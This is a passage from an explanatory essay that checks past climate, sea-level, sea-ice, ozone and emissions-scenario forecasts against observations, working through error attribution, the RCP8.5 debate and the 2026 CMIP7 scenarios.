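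The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. made a different complaint. He commented under Schmidt's post that the paper had confirmed the "long obvious" fact that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". A reader replied that a doctor who estimates the risk from one pack of cigarettes a day and from two isn't wrong just because the patient smokes one and a half. Both have a point, because the doctor may understand smoking very well, but an insurer who assumed two packs a day would still have priced the policy wrongly.

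Anyone planning for actual temperatures is affected by a projection's whole error, whether it came from wrong inputs or wrong science. A government that took the IPCC's main projection at face value in 1990 prepared for over a third more warming than had occurred by 2017. The corrected score of 0.86 wouldn't have saved it any money, and nobody could have made the correction in 1990 because it requires forcing data from the following decades.

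### The slowdown of 1998 to 2012

From about 1998 to 2012, the surface warmed more slowly than most models had projected, although greenhouse gases kept rising. Some critics took this "hiatus" as proof that the models were too sensitive to greenhouse gases, while some scientists denied that warming had slowed. In 2015, Karl and colleagues corrected the temperature records, partly to account for a switch from ships to buoys in measuring sea temperature, and found no slowdown compared with 1950 to 1999.

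Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues (2016), in *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown*, disagreed with both camps. They accepted the corrected data but objected to the 1950 to 1999 baseline, which includes about two decades when aerosols roughly offset the effect of greenhouse gases and temperature stayed flat. Warming was significantly slower from 2001 to 2014 than from 1972 to 2001. They attributed the slowdown mainly to natural variability in the Pacific, where stronger trade winds cooled the surface, and partly to small volcanic eruptions and lower solar activity.

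Climate models produce such swings, but at random times, so averaging many runs removes them. Fyfe and colleagues examined 262 runs. Ten happened to have the Pacific in the right phase, and these reproduced the slow warming, which is good evidence that the models' physics could accommodate the slowdown. The result also shows that a multi-model average can't forecast a particular decade closely and will sometimes be far off if used as a ten-year forecast.

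Forecasts of longer averages held up better. The Oxford Martin School's *It’s time we sorted out climate ‘blips’* describes a 1999 forecast that the decade to 2012 would be 0.25 °C warmer than the decade to 1996. The forecast was accurate to within a few hundredths of a degree, even though the later decade included the slowdown in warming.

The IPCC wrote its 2013 report while the slowdown was still under way. It forecast that 2016–2035 would likely be 0.3 to 0.7 °C warmer than 1986–2005, barring major eruptions or lasting changes in the sun's output. It set this range by expert judgement, using raw model projections and projections constrained by recent observations. Fabius Maximus (2013), a blog, quotes the IPCC's remark that the implied rates of warming, 0.10 to 0.23 °C per decade, were lower "as a result of the hiatus".

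The climate scientist Ed Hawkins checked the forecast ten years later in Climate Lab Book's *Comparing climate predictions with subsequent observations* (2023). The years 2016 to 2022 fell in the middle to warmer half of the range, and 2023 was on track for the upper end. Hawkins thought the forecast was reasonable but "perhaps a little cautious". He would have raised the bottom of the range to 0.4 °C, because the older records had missed some of the rapid warming in the Arctic.

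The forecast may now prove too low. The top of its range is about 1.3 °C above the late nineteenth century on the 2013 report's own baseline, or somewhat more with revised records. *Global Temperature in 2025, 2026, 2027* (Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues, 2025) puts the average for 2023 to 2025 at 1.5 °C above 1880–1920. An El Niño raised that figure, but those years fall near the middle of the forecast period, and the second half will probably be warmer than the first. The forecast can't be fully scored until the period ends in 2035.

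### The record warmth since 2023

The newest broad comparison is Zeke Hausfather's December 2025 Skeptical Science post, *Comparing climate models with observations*. It covers the three generations of models that accompanied the IPCC's 2007, 2013 and 2021 reports. The results depend heavily on the starting year. For warming since 1970, the 2007 generation is almost exactly right, the 2013 generation is about 10% too fast and the 2021 generation is about 23% too fast.

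Those long comparisons are only partly tests of forecasting. Lewis (2023), a frequent critic of the models, notes that modellers already knew about most of the warming since 1970 when they built and tuned them. The 2007 generation dates from about 2004 and the 2013 generation from about 2011, so only the years since then test their forecasts. Over those years, the world has warmed faster than the models projected. The observed trend moves above the range covering 90% of the 2007 generation's runs for start dates between 2002 and 2004, depending on the temperature record. The trend over the past 18 years is also above the 2013 generation's 90% range.

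The 2021 generation of climate models comes closer to recent trends, but partly because some of the models are more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the IPCC thought likely. Instead of using the raw average, the IPCC made its own projections, which were nearer to those of the older models. Excluding the "hot" models gives a similar result, and the remaining models match the warming since 1970, with recent trends still within their range. Expert judgement appears to have improved on the model average in this case.

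The observed trend over the 15 years to 2025 was about 0.4 °C per decade. This is further above the projections of the 2013 generation of models than the trend during the slowdown was below them. Hausfather thinks natural variation quite likely accounts for some of the gap, since the period began with a strong La Niña (the cool counterpart of El Niño) and ended soon after an El Niño. He puts human-caused warming at about 0.27 °C per decade, which would fit the screened models. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the slowdown as noise but treat all of the recent surge as a change in the trend.

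Skeptical Science's *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026* (2026), updated in July, gives 2026 about a one-in-three chance of beating the 2024 record and puts its central forecast for 2027 well above that record. Hansen and colleagues expect 1.7 °C in 2027 and say this would further confirm that warming is accelerating. But a record during an El Niño is weak evidence about the underlying trend. How far temperatures fall in the next La Niña will be a better test of whether the older projections were too low.

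## Sea level, ice and ozone: checking what a projection left out

A sea-level projection can go wrong in more places than a temperature projection, because it adds up several separate forecasts. Seawater expands as it warms, glaciers melt, and the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica lose or gain ice. People also move water between land and sea by pumping groundwater and filling reservoirs. The error in the total is the sum of the errors in the parts:

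Error in total = error in expansion + glaciers + Greenland + Antarctica + land water

A projected total can be accurate even when its parts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The scorer therefore needs to check each part as well as the total, and to include any part the report left out as a forecast of zero.

### The 1995 projection and its parts

Satellites have measured global sea level since the early 1990s, which makes the IPCC's 1995 report (published in 1996) a good one to test. Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Earth's Future*. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the report's most likely projected rise over the next 30 years was almost 8 cm, and the sea rose by 9 cm.

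The IPCC's projection was much more accurate than an extension of the past trend, which is a sensible baseline. The 1995 report estimated that sea level had risen about 18 cm over the previous century. Continuing at that rate would have given 5.4 cm in 30 years, an error of 3.6 cm. The IPCC's error was about 1 cm, which gives a skill score of roughly 0.7.

The report projected total sea level rise more accurately than it projected the individual components. It underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm, which is twice the error in the total, so its estimates for the other components must together have been at least 1 cm too high.

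A rough calculation suggests which ones. The 1995 report's best estimate for 1990 to 2100 was 49 cm, made up of 28 cm from expansion, 16 cm from glaciers, 6 cm from Greenland and −1 cm from Antarctica, where the authors expected extra snowfall to outweigh melting. The Antarctic Environments Portal, which summarises Antarctic research for policymakers, gives each part's share of the observed rise from 1993 to 2018. Applying the two sets of shares to the 8 cm and the 9 cm gives:

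| Part | Projected (cm) | Observed (cm) | Error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion of seawater | 4.6 | 4.1 | +0.5 |
| Glaciers | 2.6 | 1.8 | +0.8 |
| Greenland | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Antarctica | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.9 |
| Water stored on land | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 8.0 | 9.0 | −1.0 |

The split is approximate because the projected shares are for a whole century and the observed ones stop in 2018. It understates the ice-sheet error, partly because Greenland has contributed more than the table implies. Plaisance (2025), in the Tulane release, puts Greenland's contribution over the 30 years at nearly 2 cm. Still, the projection probably did overestimate expansion and glacier melt, and this offset its underestimate of ice-sheet loss and its omission of land water.

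The release gives two reasons for the ice-sheet error. Scientists in the mid-1990s knew little about how warm ocean water could destabilise parts of the Antarctic ice sheet from below, and Greenland's ice has flowed into the sea faster than anyone foresaw.

Törnqvist presents the result as some of the best proof that scientists can make credible projections. This seems fair for the total over 30 years, but it is much weaker evidence for projections to the end of the century, because the sources of sea-level rise differ greatly in how much water they can add. The world's glaciers outside the two ice sheets hold enough water to raise the sea by only about 30 cm, while Greenland holds enough for about 7 m and Antarctica for nearly 60 m. An overestimate of glacier melt therefore can't offset an underestimate of ice-sheet loss for long. A planner in 1996 would have been better off with a forecast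 that got the ice sheets right but missed the total by 2 cm.

### The 2001 and 2007 reports

The next report, from 2001, did worse on total sea level rise. Its best estimate was under 2 mm a year. *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections* (Rahmstorf et al., 2007) found that satellites had measured a rise of 3.3 ± 0.4 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. The sea was rising along the very top of the report's range, a limit that already allowed for uncertainty about ice on land.

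The 2001 report estimated that sea level rose by 1 to 2 mm a year during the twentieth century. The observed rate over the forecast period was 3.3 mm a year. Extrapolating the middle of the earlier range, 1.5 mm, would have given a rate 1.8 mm too low, and the models' forecast of 2 mm was 1.3 mm too low. That gives a skill score of about 0.3, so the models were only a little more accurate than the past trend.

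Rahmstorf and colleagues attributed most of the fast rise to thermal expansion and glaciers, and described the ice sheets' contribution as small but growing quickly. The 2001 report had expected Antarctica to change sea level by between −17 and +2 cm from 1990 to 2100, a range that made a gain of ice much more likely than a loss. Rahmstorf and colleagues also warned that natural variability could explain much of the gap between the projected and observed rise over so short a period. The gap has since narrowed somewhat, because researchers found that an instrument on the first satellite had drifted. *Reconciling global mean and regional sea level change in projections and observations* (Wang, Church and colleagues, 2021) cites a rise of about 3 mm a year since 1993 from corrected records, which is still faster than the 2001 report projected.

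The IPCC's 2007 report projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 m by the 2090s. This range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, which the IPCC thought it understood too poorly to quantify. The report assumed that ice would keep flowing at the rates of 1993 to 2003. It said that if the flow instead increased in proportion to warming, the upper figures would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 m, and that larger values were possible. Many readers nevertheless concluded that the IPCC had become less worried, because the range was much narrower than before and its top was nearly 30 cm lower.

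The 0.59 m was the top of a range that covered only the processes that could be modelled, so it would be a mistake to score it as a forecast of the total rise. The report stated this openly, but its summary table put the warning in a column heading, and people lose headings when they copy numbers. An engineer who designed a sea wall for 0.59 m had in effect assumed that faster ice flow would add nothing.

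The reports up to 2001 come from *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (2018), which collected projections published since 1982. The full series is:

| IPCC report | Projected rise by about 2100 (m) | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.31–1.1 | Extremes of all four scenarios |
| 1995 | 0.13–0.94 | Extremes of all scenarios |
| 2001 | 0.09–0.88 | Extremes of 35 scenarios |
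| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 | All main scenarios, without faster ice flow |
| 2013 | 0.26–0.82 | Likely ranges of all main scenarios |
| 2021 | 0.28–1.01 | Likely ranges of all main scenarios, with a separate case for ice-sheet instability |

The top of the range fell three times in a row and then rose twice. The reports weren't estimating the same quantity each time, and the end dates and the meaning of the ranges also changed, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the projections fail the revision test. The 1995 figures fell mainly because the temperature projections had fallen, while the 2007 figures fell partly because they left something out.

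The earliest report, from 1990, projected too much sea level rise. Its main scenario projected a rise of about 6 cm a decade over the following century, and about 20 cm by 2030. The observed rate since 1993 has been about 3.4 cm a decade. Some of the error must have come from the forcing, which grew more slowly than the report projected.

### Testing the 2013 projections

The 2013 report added faster ice flow back into its sea level projections. These projections start in 2007, so enough years have passed for a preliminary test.

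Wang and colleagues compared the projections with observations for 2007 to 2018. El Niño alone can move global sea level by several millimetres, enough to distort a trend over only twelve years, so they used a regression to remove its effects and those of a slower cycle in the Pacific. After this adjustment, the satellite data showed a rise of 3.8 to 4.0 mm a year, depending on the dataset. The projections gave 3.8 or 3.9 mm, depending on the emissions scenario. The two therefore agree to within 0.2 mm a year, though the uncertainty in the projected trends is around 0.6 mm either way.

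Wang and colleagues also tested acceleration, which matters more for the end of the century. In tide-gauge records since 1970, sea level rise accelerated by about 0.06 mm/yr². The projections for 2007 to 2032 give 0.035 in the scenario with strong emission cuts, 0.048 in the middle scenario and 0.067 in the high one. The observed figure is closest to the high scenario, but the uncertainty is large enough that it is consistent with all three. They conclude that the near-term match doesn't establish how fast the ice sheets will lose ice late in the century.

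The 2013 sea-level projections had a different problem. They were more accurate for the total rise than for its parts. Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* used satellite data for 2007 to 2022 and found that projections and observations agreed over 96% of the ocean area studied, after filtering out natural variability. The global average rise was projected at 4.0 mm a year and observed at 3.7 mm. But the rise from expansion and ocean circulation was projected at 1.6 mm a year and observed at 0.7 mm, and the rise from added water was projected at 2.3 mm and observed at 1.8 mm.

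If both parts were that much too high, the total should have been too high by 1.4 mm, not 0.3 mm. The two figures differ because the observed parts add up to only 2.5 mm, which leaves 1.2 mm of the measured rise unexplained. At least one of the measurements must be incomplete or wrong, so the calculated errors in the parts are unreliable. It helps to check that the observed parts add up to the observed total before scoring the parts of any forecast.

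More recent rates are higher, but they depend on who measures them and over which years. Nauels, Möller and colleagues cite 3.84 mm a year since 2018 (range 3.01 to 4.67 mm) in *Sea Level Emulator Intercomparison Project (SLEIP) Phase 1*. A status brief from the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) gives 4.7 mm a year for 2014 to 2023 and 5.9 mm for 2024 alone. The brief also reports that extending the tide-gauge trends of 1970 to 2023 to 2050 supports the middle of the IPCC's 2021 projections. This is useful to a planner with a 25-year horizon, but such an extrapolation can't predict a change in how an ice sheet behaves.

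### The low-confidence case of 2021

The 2021 report handled the ice sheets in a new way. For very high emissions, it gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 m of sea level rise by 2100, based on processes rated at medium confidence or higher. It separately described a case in which Antarctic ice shelves break up early and tall ice cliffs then collapse. The report said that a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 in that case "cannot be ruled out".

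The IPCC's graph shows this case as a dashed line above the shaded likely ranges. The line marks the 83rd percentile of projections that include these processes, but according to the caption it isn't part of a likely range because confidence is low. Turner (2023) notes in *Illustrative Multi-Centennial Projections of Global Mean Sea Level Rise* that the IPCC could not rule out a rise of more than 15 m by 2300 under very high emissions.

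This is better than what the IPCC did in 2007, because it gives planners a number for the bad case, which they can use for a nuclear power station and ignore for a beach car park. But it is still only a statement about what is possible, so no outcome in 2100 could refute it.

Later research hasn't settled the matter. Nauels and colleagues ran seven simplified sea-level models, in 13 versions, with the same warming. For a scenario often used to represent current policies, their central estimates for 2300 averaged 2.08 m, but the range across models was 0.97 to 11 m. Antarctica was the largest source of disagreement. Estimates for thermal expansion and glaciers were fairly similar across models, but Nauels and colleagues attribute this largely to shared formulas and calibration data, so the similarity adds little evidence.

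### Arctic summer sea ice

Melting sea ice hardly affects sea level because the ice already floats, but climate models also project its extent. *Arctic sea ice decline* (Stroeve et al., 2007) compared the observed extent each September, when Arctic ice reaches its yearly minimum, with simulations from the models behind the IPCC's 2007 report. From 1953 to 2006, the observed extent shrank by 7.8% per decade, against 2.5% in the average of the models. From 1979, when the satellite record begins, the figures were 9.1% and 4.3%. Hardly any individual model run lost ice as fast as the real Arctic.

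The gap then widened. The minimum fell to a record low in 2007 and again in 2012, when it was about 3.4 million square kilometres, roughly half the normal level in the 1980s. The models prepared for the 2013 report did better, but on average they still underestimated the rate of ice loss. Some scientists gave up on the models and extrapolated the recent trend. Peter Wadhams, a sea-ice specialist at Cambridge, predicted in 2012 that the Arctic would lose its summer ice by 2015 or 2016.

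No year from 2013 to 2025 broke the 2012 record low for Arctic sea ice extent, and the 2025 minimum was about 4.6 million square kilometres. *Minimal Arctic sea ice loss in the last 20 years* (England et al., 2025) found no statistically significant decline in September ice since 2005. It also found that climate models produce pauses of this length fairly often, even with high emissions, when natural variability offsets the warming.

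Natural variability probably also contributed to the rapid loss before 2012. The models appear to greatly underestimate the loss if the comparison ends in 2012, and to overestimate it if the comparison starts then. Over the whole satellite record, the ice has shrunk by about 12% per decade relative to its 1981–2010 average. The models' average decline is still somewhat too slow, but the error is much smaller than it seemed in 2012.

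*Sea Ice Trends in Climate Models Only Accurate in Runs with Biased Global Warming* (Rosenblum and Eisenman, 2017) found a more serious fault by checking ice loss and global warming together. The model runs that reproduced the observed loss of Arctic ice had warmed the whole planet too much. With the right amount of warming, the models lost too little ice. Scoring the ice alone would have favored runs that got it right only because they warmed too much.

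Most models made the opposite error in the Antarctic. They projected that its sea ice would shrink, but it expanded slightly until about 2014, before dropping to record lows in 2023. For a few decades, a forecast of the world's total sea ice would have looked more accurate than a forecast for either pole, because the two errors partly cancelled out.

### Why no model foresaw the ozone hole

Unlike the scientists who projected sea-level rise in 2007, those who forecast ozone loss in the 1970s and early 1980s did not know what their forecasts left out.

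Ozone in the stratosphere, 15 to 30 km up, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a later reaction and repeats the process, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

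The US National Academy of Sciences then estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions continued at a constant rate:

| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% |
| 1979 | About 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimates swung because they depended on the speeds of dozens of chemical reactions, and laboratories kept remeasuring those speeds. In 1977, for example, a new experiment found that one reaction between hydrogen and nitrogen compounds was tens of times faster than people had thought. In the models, this made chlorine destroy far more ozone. Other measurements in the following years brought the estimates back down.

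The series does well on the revision test, and by 1984 a minister could reasonably have concluded that the problem was minor and getting smaller.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. A NASA satellite had measured the low values too, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors. The loss was many times larger than forecast, came decades earlier, and occurred where the models had predicted nothing unusual.

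The models contained only reactions between gases. In the lower stratosphere, most chlorine sits in two compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, that don't attack ozone. As gases they barely react with each other, so in the models the chlorine stayed locked up. But the Antarctic winter is cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere, and on the surface of the cloud particles the two compounds react quickly:

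HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) builds up in the dark. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into single atoms, which destroy much of the ozone within weeks. A ring of strong winds called the polar vortex keeps the cold air in place while this happens. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the cloud reaction in 1986, and aircraft measurements in 1987 confirmed that chlorine was responsible.

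Scientists calculated the uncertainty ranges by varying the speeds of the reactions in the model, so the ranges could not include the effect of a reaction that the model left out. The estimates from 1979 and 1984 differ by a factor of about five, yet all of them missed the ozone hole. The ranges in any assessment have the same limitation, because they cover only uncertainty about the causes that the scientists considered. A revision test can't detect a missing cause either, if every report in the series omits it.

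### The 1992 warning of an Arctic hole

In 1992, scientists had the chemistry right but still made a forecast that failed. On 3 February, NASA announced that its aircraft had found record levels of chlorine monoxide, the compound that forms when chlorine attacks ozone, over New England and eastern Canada. It warned that an ozone hole could open over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere that spring. Within days the US Senate voted 96 to 0 to phase out CFCs faster, and President George H. W. Bush soon brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995.

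The ozone hole didn't form because the Arctic stratosphere warmed in late January. The clouds evaporated, and most of the chlorine returned to harmless compounds before there was enough sunlight to cause severe ozone loss. Critics have cited the episode ever since as an example of scientists raising a false alarm.

As with Hansen's Scenario B, the error came mainly from the inputs. The chemistry was sound, and the Arctic did lose a lot of ozone in the unusually cold winters of 2011 and 2020. But NASA couldn't forecast the next six weeks of weather. The Arctic vortex is weaker than the Antarctic one and often breaks up early, so past winters already suggested that a hole would probably not form. A forecast such as "a 20% chance, depending on how long the cold lasts" would have been more useful, and people could have scored it later along with similar warnings.

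The warning also came from a research team rather than a consensus assessment. The team issued it in the middle of an expedition, based on measurements a few weeks old and without outside review. The ozone assessments, which take years to produce, made no such forecast for that spring.

### Forecasts of recovery

Since the Montreal Protocol took effect, the assessments have forecast when ozone will return to its 1980 level, before the hole appeared. The 2002 assessment projected that this would happen over Antarctica around 2050. The 2006 assessment moved the date to about 2065, largely because scientists had underestimated both the CFCs still held in old equipment and the time air takes to reach the polar stratosphere. The Antarctic date has hardly changed since. The 2022 assessment put recovery at around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the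 World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

Nobody can score these dates yet, but the forecast's components can already be tested. The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, measured against its level before the hole. The treaty controls these chemicals, and their decline has broadly matched what the assessments projected.

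Ozone itself varies much more from year to year, so a single year's hole is poor evidence on recovery in either direction, and levels of ozone-depleting chemicals are a better guide. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a peak loss more than 25% below the average for 1990 to 2010. The next hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the ocean and atmosphere, attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and estimates that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. The UN's Ozone Secretariat adds that the ozone inside it was less depleted than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

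A stronger test is whether ozone is recovering at the heights and in the months that the chemistry implies. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in satellite data and concluded with 95% confidence that the fall in ozone-depleting chemicals was the main cause.

*Updated global and regional trends of stratospheric ozone profiles* (2026) reports that, outside the polar regions, models show a slightly stronger ozone recovery in the upper stratosphere than observations do. Lower down, models and satellite data both show ozone declining over the tropics, but at mid-latitudes the models show a slight increase that the satellite data don't. These differences are small, but they make the models somewhat more optimistic about recovery than the observations.

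The recovery forecasts also left out some emissions from ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. The Montreal Protocol doesn't restrict this use, because its negotiators expected little to leak and production to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* which found that this use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. About 3.6% of the material escapes, rather than the 0.5% originally assumed. At current rates, the leaks could delay ozone recovery at mid-latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11), to about 2073.

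Without the 7-year delay, the study's recovery date of 2073 would be 2066. The 2022 assessment projects that ozone outside the polar regions will recover by about 2040, so the study must use a different measure of recovery, perhaps the amount of chlorine in the air rather than the amount of ozone. The delay is more useful than the date, and the error behind it was about industry, since the chemistry of the leaked gases is well understood.

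NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) presents the executive summary of the next assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026. Comparing the new recovery dates with those of 2022 will be a fair test only if both assessments count leaks from factories in the same way.

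## Emissions and solar power: checking assumptions about people and technology

A forecast of carbon dioxide emissions, like one of AI capability, depends on investment, policy and invention, and people can change all three after reading the forecast. Energy researchers split emissions into four factors, a breakdown called the Kaya identity:

CO₂ emissions = population × GDP per person × energy per unit of GDP × CO₂ per unit of energy

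The growth rates of the four factors add up to roughly the growth rate of emissions, so a scorer can trace an error in the total to the factor that caused it, as with the parts of sea-level rise.

### Scenarios without probabilities

IPCC assessments have used four generations of emissions scenarios. The IPCC produced the 1990, 1992 and 2000 sets, and outside researchers began publishing the fourth in 2011. The designers didn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, so their calibration can't be tested. We can only check where actual emissions fell within each set, and a set may deliberately include extreme scenarios.

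People used the scenarios as forecasts anyway. One of the 1990 scenarios was called "business as usual". Pedersen, Santos and colleagues (2020) report in *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* that the IPCC dropped this label after criticism at its own sessions. People continued to treat scenarios as forecasts after the label was dropped. Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) point out in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* that the IPCC's 2019 report on the oceans and ice focused on one very low scenario and one very high one. Readers of such a comparison easily conclude that the high scenario is what will happen if governments do nothing.

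### How the verdict changed with the date of scoring

Van Vuuren, who has helped design several generations of emissions scenarios, compared those from 2000 with data for 1990 to 2000. He found only small inconsistencies and saw no immediate need for an update.

Then emissions accelerated. *Target atmospheric CO2*, by Hansen's group, reported that fossil fuel emissions were growing at a rate close to the highest IPCC scenario. Other researchers asked whether the top of the scenario range was too low. Someone scoring the forecasts in 2009 would have concluded, with about a decade of supporting data, that the IPCC was underestimating emissions.

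Growth slowed again after 2012. Pedersen and colleagues compared all four sets of scenarios with actual emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1990 and 2018. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year, or about 60% in total, which was close to the medium scenarios in the three later sets. Only the 1990 set was too low as a whole, because emissions rose above its highest scenario after 2000. The researchers concluded that the scenarios had not systematically overestimated or underestimated global emissions.

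Some of this accuracy came from errors that cancelled out. Most scenarios projected too much emissions growth for the rich countries of the OECD and too little for the rest of the world, notably China and India. They were therefore a good guide to the world total but not to emissions in Asia.

Burgess and colleagues started from a later year and judged the scenarios more harshly. They examined baselines, which are scenarios that assume no new climate policy and sometimes exclude existing policy too. From 2005 to 2017, emissions grew more slowly than in 83% of the baselines in the IPCC's fifth assessment and 73% of those prepared for its sixth.

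Burgess and colleagues then calculated the signed error in the annual growth rate of each Kaya factor. The projections were accurate for population and about right globally for energy per unit of GDP. The main error was in growth in GDP per person, which most baselines overestimated almost everywhere. The recession of 2008–2009 explains nearly all of this error in the OECD but little of it in developing regions, where the projections were often 1 to 3 percentage points a year too high. An error of 2 points a year makes projected income about 27% too high after twelve years. Burgess and colleagues point to events such as the Syrian civil war and Venezuela's economic crisis, which smooth growth projections leave out.

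| Scored by | Period | Where emissions fell |
|---|---|---|
| Van Vuuren | 1990–2000 | Broadly consistent with the 2000 set |
| *Target atmospheric CO2* | Up to about 2007 | Growing at close to the highest rate |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 1990–2018 | Near the medium scenarios |
| Burgess and colleagues | 2005–2017 | Below most baselines |

The last two results are compatible, because emissions can lie inside a range and still be lower than four-fifths of the scenarios in it. Both teams had a stake in the question. Van Vuuren co-wrote the first paper, and the second team included Justin Ritchie and Roger Pielke Jr., both prominent critics of the high scenarios. The 83% is also less precise than it looks, because the fifth assessment's baselines came from only about 14 models and so amount to far fewer independent forecasts than there are baselines.

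### RCP8.5 and the return to coal

The most disputed scenario is RCP8.5, the highest of the four Representative Concentration Pathways published in 2011. It is named for its forcing of 8.5 W/m² in 2100. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes the scenario, which assumes a large population, fairly slow income growth, modest technical progress and no climate policy. In it, emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. *On the death of RCP8.5*, a May 2026 post by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, places the scenario at around the 90th percentile of the baselines available when it was created.

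In *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?*, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) investigated why the scenarios include so much coal. The world produced about 150 exajoules of coal energy in 2016. In the middle 60% of the fifth assessment's baseline scenarios, production reaches 360 to 760 exajoules in 2100, an increase of 140% to 400%.

They traced the increase to a 1997 theory called learning by extracting, which says that people learn from mining how to reach poorer deposits more cheaply. If this improvement compounds for decades, nearly all the coal in the ground becomes affordable to mine. Nobody had tested the theory against data. Models that relied on it switched to coal when cheaper oil and gas ran short, and some turned coal into liquid fuel. Energy forecasters had been overestimating future coal use in much the same way since the 1970s.

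Ritchie and Dowlatabadi called RCP8.5 "exceptionally unlikely", which on the IPCC's scale means a probability of at most 1%, but they argued for this judgement without calculating a probability. As support, they cited a 2013 peak in China's coal production, which has since risen well above that level. Even so, the world is far from a path to five times as much coal.

Many research papers nevertheless presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual". Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenario and the climate scientists who used it. But Riahi and colleagues, who built it, also called it "a relatively conservative business as usual case", as quoted in a climate blog post (Kummer, 2015). A climate scientist who trusted that description had little reason to think the scenario was extreme.

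### Did policy change the outcome?

Defenders of RCP8.5 argue that it was a reasonable warning and that the world then acted on it. Chris Smith, who helped design the newest scenarios, says in *Factcheck* by McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and became implausible because the world curbed the growth in emissions. Van Vuuren says in the same article that it was never a likely outcome. Both can be right, since an outcome with, for example, a 5% chance is plausible but unlikely.

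Hausfather, Peters and Forster tried to estimate how much policy and technology have lowered projected warming. A scenario based on current policies gives about 1.7 °C less warming in 2100 than RCP8.5, but only 0.7 °C less than the average baseline, which is a fairer guide to where the world was heading. By this estimate, the other 1 °C comes from comparing against an extreme scenario rather than from real progress. The 0.7 °C figure is rough and perhaps slightly too low, because the baselines already included some of the fall in clean-energy costs since 2011.

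If climate policy had caused most of the gap that Burgess and colleagues found, the baselines' largest error among the Kaya factors should have been in CO₂ per unit of energy. They overestimated that factor only slightly, and income explains most of the gap up to 2017. The policy defence is stronger for later decades, when energy agencies expect far less coal use than the baselines do.

### The 2026 replacement

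Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the scenarios for the IPCC's next assessment in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, published in April. They write that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. They also dropped many of the lowest-emission scenarios, because emissions have not fallen as those scenarios required.

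The new High scenario assumes that governments roll back climate policy and that clean technology gets cheaper more slowly than it has been. Its designers state that it is not business as usual. The Medium scenario keeps policy as it stood in 2025, and they warn against treating it as the most likely outcome either.

Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities. They define "plausible" as having a non-negligible likelihood and admit that this is a subjective judgement. Other researchers have produced probabilistic emissions projections, but Van Vuuren and colleagues think there is too little agreement on the choices such projections require. This is a weak reason for giving none. Researchers disagree about those choices whether or not anyone publishes a number, and *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) shows that such projections can be made. In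 its projections, the second-highest of the older scenarios is more probable than Hausfather and Peters had judged it. A planner could learn more from that disagreement than from the word "plausible".

The final figures appeared in September. According to *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026), annual emissions in the High scenario are 55 billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2100, compared with about 126 billion in SSP5-8.5. Total emissions from 2024 to 2100 are about half those in SSP5-8.5. This is the first substantial cut to the highest scenario, since the highest scenarios in the three previous generations of climate modelling all led to similar warming.

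The delay matters as well as the size of the cut. The scenarios behind the 2021 report used historical data ending in 2015, so several of the years they projected had already passed when the report came out. The new scenarios match observed emissions up to 2023.

In May 2026 US President Donald Trump claimed that the UN's top climate committee had admitted that its RCP8.5 projections were wrong. The IPCC replied that it does not own the scenarios. This is formally correct, but *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) describes scenarios developed outside the IPCC as IPCC scenarios in practice, with the IPCC's legitimacy but not its constraints. A reader who saw RCP8.5 throughout an IPCC report could reasonably assume that the IPCC endorsed it.

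### Solar power: costs that kept falling

The coal theory allowed miners decades of compounding improvement. Energy models were much less generous to makers of solar panels.
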